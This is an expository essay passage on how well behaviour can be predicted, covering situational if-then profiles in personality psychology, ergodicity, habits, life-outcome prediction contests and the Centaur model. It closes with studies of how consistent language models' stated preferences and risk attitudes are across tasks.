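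Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation by its place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. Shoda and his colleagues thought that too much can vary within a dining hall. In a preliminary study, researchers asked children and staff to tell them "everything" about particular children, and noted the conditions that people added without prompting, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features kept turning up: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with another child or an adult. The team chose five situations that combined these features:

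- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- an adult warned the child;
- an adult punished the child with a "time out" from the group's activity;
- another child made a friendly approach;
- an adult praised the child.

Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. To remove this common pattern, the researchers gave each child a standardised score in each situation. Suppose the average child shouts insults after 10 per cent of adult warnings, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A child who does so after 30 per cent of warnings gets a score of 2, because she is two standard deviations above the average for that situation. Her five scores together are her *if-then profile*, which psychologists also call a behavioural signature.

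The researchers then split each child's encounters into two sets, calculated a profile from each, and correlated the five scores in one with the five in the other. If the variation in a child's scores across situations were only noise, the correlations would average zero. The table gives the average correlation for all five situations and for the three unpleasant ones alone.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
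|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | — | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

(Physical aggression has no figure in the middle column because almost no child hit anybody after being praised.) The five-situation averages were all too high to be due to chance. Among the unpleasant situations, the results for whining and friendly talk could have been due to chance, but many children evidently responded differently to being teased, warned and punished, each in their own pattern that lasted throughout the summer.

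One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child approached him nicely. His two profiles correlated at 0.89. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child approached him nicely, and his profiles correlated at 0.49.

A correlation based on five points is very rough, though. If a child's profiles were pure noise, the correlation between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so one child's 0.49 is weak evidence by itself. The average over the whole group is stronger evidence, but at 0.47 it is still a moderate correlation. The shape of a profile in one half of the encounters accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in its shape in the other half.

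Mischel distinguishes two kinds of consistency that can exist together. People differ in their average level of a behaviour, which Epstein's averages measure, and in how that behaviour varies from one situation to another. Two boys may be equally aggressive overall, one towards people who have power over him and the other towards people he has power over. A teacher who knew only their averages would predict the same behaviour from both.

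The shape of these profiles may also explain why people feel more consistent than Newcomb's figures suggest. Mischel and Philip Peake observed the conscientiousness of 63 college students in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious did not keep their rank order across situations any better than the others. But when Shoda reanalysed the data, these students' profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who thought themselves inconsistent had almost no stability. This is a reanalysis of one trait at one college, but it suggests that people who call themselves consistent may mean that they are conscientious in the same situations over time.

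### Linked beliefs, goals and feelings

A stable profile needs some cause that stays the same while behaviour changes. Mischel and Shoda proposed that each person has a network of mental units of five kinds: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting. Some pairs of units raise each other's activity, and others lower it. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units connect.

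One of Mischel and Shoda's examples is a person waiting for the results of medical tests. Some feature of the situation activates the thought that her health is in danger. This makes her anxious, so she looks for more signs of danger, and finding them strengthens the thought. The thought also activates a belief that she can't control what happens, then an expectation that things will end badly, and then whatever plans she has for protecting herself. Another patient in the same waiting room may associate the tests less strongly with danger, and read a magazine instead of looking for signs of it.

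A person's network can stay the same while the behaviour it produces changes completely. For example, one person gets irritated when others ignore her, and another gets irritated when others tell him personal stories. She is irritable and he is content at a party where hardly anyone starts a conversation, but he is irritable and she is content at a party where many guests tell personal stories.

Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people with different networks and exposed each of them to 15 situations. The average profile stability was 0.66. The simulated people also differed in their overall levels of behaviour, although the program contained no unit for a general tendency to behave in any particular way. This shows that such networks could produce both kinds of consistency, but it isn't evidence that people have such networks. Mischel and Shoda also acknowledge that the 0.66 depends on how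 much randomness they put in.

The model also implies that the outer situation can't fully predict behaviour, because the network's current activity is part of the hidden state. Mischel and Shoda point out that someone who meets the same colleague in the same office on two days is never in quite the same state of mind both times.

One possible objection to the model is that somebody could draw a network to produce nearly any pattern of behaviour. Researchers can test the model if they measure part of the network before predicting behaviour. For instance, they could ask people how strongly they expect rejection, and predict that those who expect it most will become unusually upset when a partner ignores or criticises them, but not when a partner is late with the rent.

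### How far to trust a profile

Profiles are harder to measure than averages. An average uses every observation, whereas each point in a profile uses only the observations from one kind of situation. The profile's shape depends on the differences between these points, and each difference contains the noise from two measurements. More observation should help, as it does with averages, but 167 hours per child is already a lot.

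Most later researchers have used a cheaper method. They send people short questionnaires several times a day, asking what their situation is like and how they are feeling or acting, then calculate how strongly the two are related for each person. One person may become much more talkative as a situation becomes more sociable, and another only a little. In five such studies with a total of 952 people, the reliability of these individual links averaged 0.47 and their stability over a short period averaged 0.43. Both figures are close to the camp's 0.47 for verbal aggression. The links were only weakly related to people's average behaviour or their scores on ordinary personality questionnaires, so they appear to contain information that the averages leave out.

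In diary studies, the same person usually reports the "if" and the "then" at the same moment, a weakness the camp study avoided by observing behaviour directly. Someone in a bad mood may describe a pleasant meeting as hostile and herself as irritable. The German Research Foundation (DFG) project description *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables* notes that work on these links has relied almost entirely on one method at a time, often self-report. Direct observation is still scarce. Mischel gave cost as one reason, and in 2004 he still regarded the camp findings as perhaps the strongest evidence for stable profiles.

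Researchers who sort situations after the fact can group encounters in hundreds of ways, and will probably find some grouping in which a child looks consistent. The camp study guards against this fairly well, because the researchers took their categories from other people's descriptions, and a pattern that appeared by luck in one set of encounters was unlikely to reappear in the other. But Mischel and Shoda say that profiles will be unstable if researchers choose features of situations that don't matter to the people they are studying. That is plausible, but researchers could use it, like "other things being equal", to excuse any failure, unless somebody can name better situations in advance and show that the profile is stable across them.

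Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, tried to keep the outer situation nearly constant. They put 186 students into small groups of strangers who met online once a week for six weeks, with set topics and an assistant who kept to a script. The students repeatedly rated the situation on eight dimensions, such as how positive or threatening it was, and their own state on five personality dimensions. For 28 of the 40 resulting pairs of a perception and a state, the best-fitting statistical model let the strength of the link vary between people. So people responded differently even in much the same video call, although the study doesn't show how well each person's links would repeat the following year.

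### A trait as a spread of moments

In 2001 William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a *distribution* of momentary states, which keeps both a person's average and the ups and downs around it. On this view, an extraverted woman has quiet moments like everyone else, but her lively ones are more frequent. Fleeson had people report several times a day on how they were acting. According to *How Stable, Really?* (2022), a review of research on fluctuations in such states, he found that the typical person showed most levels of most traits in ordinary life, and that one person's states differed from each other more than people differed from one another. Yet people's averages were extremely stable.

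In a hypothetical example, Ann's liveliness averages 5 on a seven-point scale and Ben's averages 4. Each person's liveliness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. If we compare them at one random moment each, Ann is livelier about 72 per cent of the time. If we compare their averages over 20 such moments, Ann's is higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

Researchers describe this balance by dividing the total variance into a *between-person* share, which reflects differences among people's averages, and a *within-person* share, which reflects how much each person varies around their own average. The between-person share is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen moments from the same people, so it is the *r* used in the Spearman-Brown formula.

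Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the between-person share of the variance ranged from 0.18 to 0.33, depending on the trait, which leaves 67 to 82 per cent within people. These between-person figures are close to the correlations that caused controversy in 1968. Their own between-person figures were higher, from 0.29 to 0.56 in the video calls and from 0.48 to 0.58 in a study of the daily lives of 1,596 people. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), which is mainly about simulating people with language models, cites a within-person share of about 72 to 74 per cent for traits that researchers inferred from Reddit posts.

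These shares depend partly on how behaviour is measured. Measurement error counts as within-person variance, so an unreliable questionnaire makes people look more changeable than they are. The Reddit figure includes such error. Self-reports can also make people look more consistent than they are, because people's descriptions of themselves may vary less than their behaviour.

Forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used for the between-person share of variance. A person's average behaviour over 20 moments correlates with their behaviour at the next moment at 0.41 if the share is 0.20, and at 0.69 if it is 0.50. Personality questionnaires also predict average behaviour better than they predict single acts. In pooled diary studies, questionnaire scores correlated with people's average behaviour at between 0.42 and 0.56, well above Mischel's 0.3.

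A distribution, like a rate, doesn't show when a person will be lively. Fleeson and his colleagues later added an explanation of why people move up and down within their distributions. It relies on much the same factors as Mischel and Shoda's network, such as goals and interpretations of events.

### What the "if" has to contain

Any observer can check whether the trigger "if somebody spills milk on him in the cafeteria" has occurred, but one boy takes the spill for an accident and another takes it for teasing. The second boy sees the spill as the same kind of event as an insult about his glasses, so a forecaster who has seen how he reacts to such insults may be able to predict how he reacts to the spill. Mischel argues that we have no reason to expect similar behaviour in two situations unless they mean the same thing to the person.

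Bauditz and colleagues call what a person encounters *contact* and how the person interprets it *construal*. Two commuters in the same traffic jam have the same contact, but one feels trapped and the other is glad of the time to listen to music. Bauditz and colleagues conclude that construal is the main source of the links between situations and states. Contact still mattered in their study of daily life. Some links became stronger or weaker, or changed direction, depending on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing.

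Putting the person's understanding into the "if" makes the conditional harder to use for prediction. "If he feels insulted, he gets angry" is probably reliable, but feeling insulted is already close to being angry, and a forecaster can't tell by looking at the cafeteria whether he will feel insulted. She needs a way to find out how he will interpret the spill before he reacts to it. She might ask him what he thinks of the boy with the milk.

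A useful conditional prediction about a person therefore often has two steps, from what happens to how the person takes it, and from there to what the person does. Suppose the liar lies 90 per cent of the time when he takes a question about the money as an accusation, and 20 per cent of the time when he doesn't. If there is an 80 per cent chance that he will hear his sister's question as an accusation, the chance that he lies to her is

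```
0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
```

If an old friend asks him in the same words, and the chance that he hears an accusation is only 10 per cent, the chance that he lies falls to 27 per cent.

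## Does what holds across people hold for one person over time?

Psychologists usually look for regularities in behaviour by measuring many people once and comparing them. To predict what one person will do, a forecaster needs to know how that person changes from one occasion to the next. A pattern found across people may not hold for one person over time, and may even be reversed.

### Fast typists and hurried typists

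*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any given typist makes more errors when typing faster than usual.

Suppose three people each type a text of 1,000 words at three speeds (the numbers are invented).

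| Typist | Slowly | At the usual pace | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, a beginner | 20 words a minute, 8 errors | 30 words a minute, 10 errors | 40 words a minute, 12 errors |
| Imran | 40 words a minute, 5 errors | 50 words a minute, 7 errors | 60 words a minute, 9 errors |
| Kate, a professional | 60 words a minute, 2 errors | 70 words a minute, 4 errors | 80 words a minute, 6 errors |

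Errors fall by 3 with each extra 20 words a minute down the middle column, but rise by 4 along any row. If Rosa's manager tells her to type at 50 words a minute instead of 30, we would predict from the middle column that her errors will fall from 10 to 7, but from her own row that they will rise to 14.

Both patterns are correct, but they answer different questions. An employer choosing between Rosa and Kate should use the column, and a manager wondering whether to hurry Rosa should use the row. Pooling all nine results doesn't help, because the best-fitting line then has 1.6 fewer errors for every extra 20 words a minute, which is true of neither the column nor the rows.

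### Ergodicity

A process is *ergodic* if the pattern across many people at one time matches the pattern in one person over many times. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because a thousand people who each roll once will get about as many sixes as one person who rolls a thousand times. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, part of an online guide to research methods, explains that if a psychological process is ergodic, researchers can learn how it works within a person by studying a population, without following anybody over time.

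The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought the idea into his field from mathematics and physics. He gave two conditions that a process must meet:

- **Homogeneity.** The same statistical description fits everybody, including the same average, the same amount of variation and the same links between variables.
- **Stationarity.** That description stays the same over time.

The three typists fail the first condition because their averages differ. Rosa will also fail the second if she practises, since her speed will go up and her errors will go down. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that group results apply to individuals only in the rare cases where a process meets such strict conditions.

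Strict ergodicity must be rare, because people differ in their average honesty and liveliness, and that alone violates the first condition. A more useful question is how much the pattern across people differs in practice from the pattern within one person over time.

### How far apart are they?

Fisher and his colleagues compared the two patterns in six existing data sets from the United States and the Netherlands. In most of them, people rated their moods one to ten times a day for six to 100 days. Some had depression, anxiety or a personality disorder, and others were healthy volunteers. One data set contained recordings of heart activity instead of ratings.

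As with the table of typists, the same data can be compared across people or within one person over time. For each occasion, the researchers correlated depressed mood with worry across people, to see whether those who felt most depressed also worried most. They then correlated the two over time for each person, to see whether that person worried more at more depressed moments. The average correlation was 0.71 across people and 0.40 within a person, with individuals ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. So depressed mood and worry rose and fell together closely in some people but were almost unrelated in others.

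The researchers made nine such comparisons and judged that the two averages agreed in four. But the individuals' correlations varied a lot in all nine. Their standard deviation was between 2.09 and 4 times that of the group correlations, and 2.84 times on average.

That ratio needs some care, because each group correlation pools dozens of people, the same ones every time, and so is bound to be fairly steady from one occasion to another. Fisher and colleagues also warn that only 68 per cent of individuals fall within a range that, judging by the group data, should cover 99.7 per cent. This sounds worse than it is, because that range describes how much the group's correlation varies, and nobody has to use it to make predictions about a person.

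The differences between individuals are real, though. Each person in the worry data gave about 130 ratings. If everybody had the same underlying correlation of 0.40, chance would spread the individual results with a standard deviation of about

```
(1 − 0.40²) / √130 ≈ 0.07
```

and the actual figure was 0.22. It was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of each rating on the next.

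These differences can matter for treatment. Therapists treat phobias by getting patients to stop avoiding what they fear, on the assumption that avoidance keeps the fear going. Across people, fear and avoidance always went together. But *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, a review of this research, reports that some individuals showed no link, and a few even tended to avoid things less when they were more afraid. Ratings like these can't show whether such patients benefit less from the usual treatment.

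Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried thought Fisher and his colleagues had set too strict a condition. Their reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, starts with the clinical trial, in which doctors compare a drug with a placebo in two groups and then prescribe the drug to individuals. Suppose a drug lowers everybody's blood pressure by 10 points. Patients start from different pressures, so the process isn't ergodic, but the trial's result still holds for each of them.

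The typists illustrate the same point. They are far from ergodic, yet all three make 2 more errors for every extra 10 words a minute. A researcher who had followed only Rosa and Imran could have predicted how Kate's errors would change when she hurried. I think a forecaster needs people to be alike only in the one relationship she relies on. But she can't check that from group averages, because a drug that lowers blood pressure by 20 points in half of the patients and does nothing for the rest has the same average effect as one that lowers it by 10 in everybody.

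### Is the past the best guide?

A person's own past behaviour may be a better guide to what they will do than other people's behaviour. Psychology students learn early that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour. Icek Ajzen, who developed a leading theory of how intentions lead to action, thought that this didn't explain much. Hearing that a woman tends to be punctual doesn't tell us why she is on time.

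Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, combined the results of 64 studies to find out when past behaviour predicts future behaviour. In a typical study, people reported how often they had recently done something, such as exercising or wearing a seat belt, and what they intended to do. A week or two later, the researchers found out what the participants had done. The correlation between past and future behaviour averaged 0.39. Intentions correlated more strongly with future behaviour, at 0.54.

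Ouellette and Wood thought that past behaviour leads to future behaviour in two ways. When somebody often repeats an action in stable surroundings, it becomes a *habit*, and the surroundings can trigger it without any decision. When an action is rare, or the surroundings keep changing, people have to think, and past behaviour matters mainly because it shapes their intentions. They therefore compared two kinds of behaviour.

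| Behaviour | Correlation with past behaviour | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly, in stable surroundings | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Once or twice a year, in unstable surroundings | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The difference in the first column fits their theory well, but each of its two figures rests on only five results. The comparison also mixes two things, because the frequent behaviours were nearly all ones that people perform in stable surroundings. Frequency could produce the difference by itself, because somebody who does a thing every day supplies more occasions to average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single acts correlate at 0.27, then averages of only four acts correlate at

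```
(4 × 0.27) / (1 + 3 × 0.27) ≈ 0.60
```

which is almost exactly the figure for habits. This doesn't refute Ouellette and Wood, who also found that past behaviour usually helped to predict future behaviour even when the researchers already knew people's intentions. But to show that the surroundings matter, somebody has to change them.

These are also correlations across people, so the 0.59 would be just as high if everyone had halved their exercise.

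### Students who changed university

Moving house changes many of a person's surroundings at once, but not their past. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students who were transferring to Texas A&M University. A month before term started and a month after, the students answered questions about exercising, watching television and reading a newspaper.

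The researchers counted a student as having a strong habit if she did something often and in stable circumstances. They then looked at four ways those circumstances might have changed: whether she did it in the same sort of place, such as at home or in a gym; whether she did it alone or with others; whether her roommates did it; and whether the setting felt similar to her.

Students with strong exercise habits kept them up if they still exercised in the same sort of place, but not if the place had changed. For students with weak habits, the place made little difference. Wood and her colleagues found a similar pattern for watching television, depending on whether the setting felt the same, and for reading newspapers, depending on whether students still read alone or still read with others.

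The change also affected which information best predicted a student's behaviour. If a student had a strong exercise habit and the setting felt much the same, her past behaviour was a good guide, because she exercised about as often whether or not she was keen to. If the setting felt different, she did roughly what she intended, so it was better to ask her about her intentions.

The expected pattern appeared in only seven of the 12 combinations of four kinds of change and three activities, once only marginally, though chance would probably have produced just one or two. When the researchers measured habits by frequency alone, most of the pattern disappeared. The students also chose their new surroundings, so perhaps those who wanted to watch less television moved in with people who had no television. Wood and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it, but only an experiment that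 assigned students to their surroundings could rule it out.

"The same surroundings" also meant less than one might think, since exercising in any gym was enough. Apart from some who had moved between colleges in one town, nobody in the study kept the same gym and the same sofa. The researchers also asked about changes in the students' whole way of life and in what they did just before each activity, but neither made a difference. They dropped breakfast from the study because they couldn't work out what prompted it. After talking to the students, they decided it was often the time of day, which they hadn't measured.

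### Predicting a whole life

Reading a newspaper and exercising are small, frequent acts. Courts, schools and welfare agencies often want to predict something larger, such as whether a family will lose its home. In 2017 Matthew Salganik and other sociologists set up a contest, the *Fragile Families Challenge*, to find out how well anyone could predict such outcomes, and they published the results in 2020.

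The contest used a study that had followed several thousand American children since their birth around the year 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six things about the same families when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades;
- the child's "grit", or perseverance;
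- whether the family lacked basics such as food or heating (*material hardship*);
- whether the family had been evicted;
- whether the main carer had lost a job;
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training.

The teams built their models using the answers for half of the families. The organisers then scored the models on families whose answers the teams had never seen, so that a model could not do well just by fitting coincidences in the data used to build it.

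The score was

```
R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of predicting the average for everyone)
```

so a perfect model scores 1, and a model that is no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers also made a benchmark that used only four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best of the 160 entries was only slightly better than this benchmark. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

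But a forecast of a rare outcome can be useful even when its R² is low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on how to score yes-or-no predictions, warns that R² is hard to compare between outcomes as different as eviction, which happened to 6 per cent of the families used to build the models, and job loss, which happened to 21 per cent. Suppose a model correctly finds that a tenth of families have a 24 per cent risk of eviction and that the rest have a 4 per cent risk. Its R² would be only about 0.06, but a housing charity could still use it to find the families who faced six times the risk of the others. A judge deciding about one of those families would be wrong to expect an eviction, since about three in four of them won't be evicted.

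### Where the errors come from

After the contest, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, whom they chose partly on the basis of the contest's predictions. They used the families' stories together with a standard way of dividing up the error of a forecast:

```
expected squared error  =  irreducible error  +  learning error
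```

*Irreducible error* is the error that would remain even with the best possible rule for predicting from the recorded facts. Two families can have identical records at age nine and different outcomes at 15, and no rule that uses only the records can be right about both. *Learning error* comes from not having found the best rule, usually because there are too few families to learn it from.

Irreducible error has several sources. Some things that affect a child's grades at 15, such as a parent's death when she is 12, happen after the survey ends. Others have already happened, but nobody asked about them, such as a neighbour helping with homework. And some answers are inaccurate or too coarse, as when a mother ticks "good" for her health on an unusually good day.

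The word "irreducible" is therefore a little misleading, because the error is irreducible only for somebody who has those facts and no others. Asking about neighbours might reduce it. But a longer questionnaire gives a model more to learn from the same number of families, so learning error may rise as irreducible error falls. More families would help only with learning error. Lundberg and colleagues think this kind of unpredictability is probably common.

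A larger test, reported in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), supports them. It used an automated procedure to try to predict hundreds of outcomes, rather than a contest to predict six. Accuracy was often low across many areas of life, even with detailed information about people over many years. Much as in the Challenge, the machine-learning models did little better than a simple procedure.

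Some things about a life are easier to predict. In 2025, *Large language models predict cognition and education* described forecasts made from short essays that British children born in 1958 had written at school. According to the paper's full title, these forecasts were close to, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. An essay is a direct sample of the abilities being forecast, whereas a survey answer about a child's household is not a sample of a later eviction. How far somebody gets in education also depends on years of work, so a single bad week affects it less than it affects whether a parent loses a job.

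### A model of ten million choices

An ambitious recent attempt to predict behaviour from behaviour is limited to laboratory experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) note that most theories of the mind cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. Binz and colleagues wanted one model for all of these.

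Researchers collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, and every choice in order. They then further trained one of Meta's language models to predict the choices and called the result *Centaur*.

Centaur's first test was on people whose sessions it had not seen, in experiments that it had. At each step, the model received everything that had happened to a person so far and gave a probability to each possible next choice. It predicted better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. The score was the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that a model had given to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored about 0.44 and the specialised models about 0.56. Turned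 back into probabilities, these are

```
e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64        e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57
```

Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for rival models. That is a clear improvement, but any single choice is still very uncertain. No model could remove all of that uncertainty, because people often answer the same question differently a few minutes later.

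Binz and his colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. One kept the task but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another offered three options instead of two. A third used logical reasoning problems, which the training data did not include. In all three cases, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original language model did.

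Most critics have objected less to Centaur's predictions than to the claim that it is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of *behaviour* without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. Centaur could probably learn any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that doesn't think could give the same answers as one that does, so matching people's answers can't show that Centaur works the way they do.

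These objections seem right, but a forecaster could accept them and still use Centaur. They matter to her when conditions change, because if a model has picked up a regularity without whatever produces it, she can't tell where the regularity will stop. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could repeat back up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Centaur had done well on new people and on the magic carpets, but anyone who relied on it to predict human performance on this test would have been badly wrong.

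### Why a choice is easier than a life

Centaur's 0.64 and the Challenge's 0.2 are different kinds of score, so they can't be compared directly. But several differences between the tasks make the next choice in an experiment easier to predict than the outcomes in the Challenge.

An experimenter decides in advance what people can do. A participant with two slot machines can press the left or right button, and if she leaves the room, her session usually isn't in the data. But a family in difficulty can move in with a grandmother, borrow money, or do something that no survey lists as an option.

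In an experiment, the forecaster also sees nearly everything relevant that happens outside the person. The text that Centaur receives contains the instructions, the options and the winnings so far, and little else happens in the few minutes while the person is choosing. The Challenge's teams had to predict across six years in which parents changed jobs, landlords sold buildings and children made new friends. Hempel's astronomer had to assume that no outside event, such as a comet hitting Mars, would interfere, whereas an experimenter can come close to guaranteeing this by controlling the room.

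To predict a person's fiftieth choice, Centaur can also use that person's previous 49 choices in the same task, made minutes earlier, and combine them with what most people do at that point. The teams also had records of each family's past, but a family may be evicted once or never, so they had no series of earlier evictions to learn from.

Finally, Centaur gets the true answer after every step. If it predicts the left button and the person presses the right button, the actual press is added to the text before the next prediction. The Challenge's teams received no such corrections when a child turned 10 or 12. Without them, errors can build up even in the laboratory. If each of ten choices has a probability of 0.64, the probability of all ten together is about 1 per cent, and a family makes many more than ten choices by the time a child is 15.

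## Does a language model behave the same way across contexts?

Repeating a prompt shows how often a language model gives each answer to that prompt. People usually want to make broader claims, such as "this model tends to be cautious" or "this model values human lives above money", and expect them to hold whether the model is writing a school essay or helping a nurse.

In 2025 one team reported that large models have coherent preferences and that these barely change when testers reword the questions. In 2026 another team put the same kind of question inside ordinary writing tasks, and many of the preferences changed.

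### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these events and asked which one they preferred, telling them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. In this kind of research, "prefers" means only that a model picks one option more often than the other.

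They then looked for a set of numbers, or *utilities*, that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The language model picks x over y with probability

```
Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is Φ(0.71), or about 76 per cent.

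Utilities can't represent circular preferences. If a model chooses the parrot over a holiday, the holiday over a bicycle and the bicycle over the parrot, no ranking fits its choices. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another.

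### The same choice inside a news article

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held when they translated the questions into seven languages, changed the capitalisation and labels, or put irrelevant text in front. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, pointed out that none of these changes gives the model a different task. A news article and a Reddit post have different readers and a different tone, and a model trained on both may have learnt to choose differently in each. Consistency across small changes to a question therefore doesn't show how the model will choose when the task changes.

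They therefore varied the *deployment context*, the task a model is working on when it makes a choice. They added a line above the question to state what the model was writing, and a line below it to instruct the model to reason within that task before picking A or B. The four tasks were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a video blog. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, the model got only the question. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

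In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were closer to matters of fact. With five models, six traits and ten possible pairs of the five contexts, there were 300 comparisons between contexts. The choices shifted by more than chance would easily explain in 37 per cent of them, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 per cent at the threshold that Trhlik and colleagues used.

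They also ran the usual robustness checks on one of the five models, Llama-3.3-70B. Paraphrasing the question produced a significant shift in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the temperature produced one in 5 per cent. For this model too, changing the task produced one in 37 per cent.

A significant shift can be small. On the factual traits, the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries changed by only 0.4 places between contexts. On matters of taste it changed by 1.9 places out of 15, and every model, compared with its own average, ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer ones higher when given the bare question.

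Another experiment repeated the work on utilities with 50 outcomes. The broad order stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's ranking in one context and its ranking in another. However, the correlation would still be 0.96 if every outcome moved four places, and about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing, while outcomes that were ranked close together, such as saving a life in one region or in another, changed places more easily.

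Exchange rates were even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair, the largest ratio in the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise must account for some of that difference, because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates. Between two typical contexts, the ratio differed by a factor of about 1.55. Ratios also become very unstable when the denominator is near zero, which may be why 5 per cent of pairs changed by a factor of roughly 38 or more. Even so, the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89 for the median comparison, so anyone who quotes such a rate needs to say which task it came from.

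The study doesn't establish why the choices differ between tasks. A model writing a Reddit post may weigh countries differently, or it may be guessing what a Reddit user would want to say, as a speechwriter does for a client she disagrees with. Someone who only wants to predict the post can ignore this distinction, but it matters more for predicting behaviour in an untested task, especially one with no reader to please. All four tasks involved writing, so the experiments can't show how much further the choices would shift in other kinds of work, such as running a warehouse.

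### Cautious pilots and cautious investors

Evidence from July 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three kinds of decision: how to steer a drone in uncertain wind, how urgently to treat a patient, and how to invest money. In each, the model received information gradually, rated how risky the situation looked, then chose one of five actions from very cautious to very bold.

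Sun and colleagues used the ratings to separate how dangerous a situation seemed from what the model did. For each model and task, they fitted a curve of expected action against perceived risk. The curve's average height was the model's *risk attitude*, and its slope was the model's *risk sensitivity*, or how sharply it became more careful as perceived risk increased.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Excluding a model after seeing the results makes a consistent order easier to find. But five models would fall in the same order in three random rankings only once in 14,400 times, so chance is a poor explanation even allowing for the choice of which model to drop. Risk sensitivity didn't carry over in the same way, so a model that reacted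 sharply to danger in one task might react mildly in another.

These results are compatible with Trhlik's, because the studies measured different things. The models' ranking, like a correlation across people, stays the same if they all shift by the same amount, so every model could be far bolder with investments than with patients and still have the same rank.

Sun and colleagues also compared actions at the same level of *perceived* risk. To forecast an agent's behaviour, we must predict how it will interpret a situation and then what it will do given that interpretation. Their measure covers only the second step. If a hospital setting makes a model perceive more risk, the model will act more cautiously there, but its measured risk attitude will not change.

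| Study | What changed | What the researchers compared | What the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The wording | One model's choices with each wording | Any effect of the task |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The writing task | One model's choices in each task | Whether models keep their order relative to one another |
| Sun and colleagues | The subject of the decision | The order of six models, at a given perceived risk | A shift that all the models share, or a change in how risky things seem |

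The three risk tasks also had the same form, in which a model reads the evidence, rates the risk and picks from five options. This may have made the models look steadier than they would have if one task had been a conversation.

### Job losses, bad smells and gift cards

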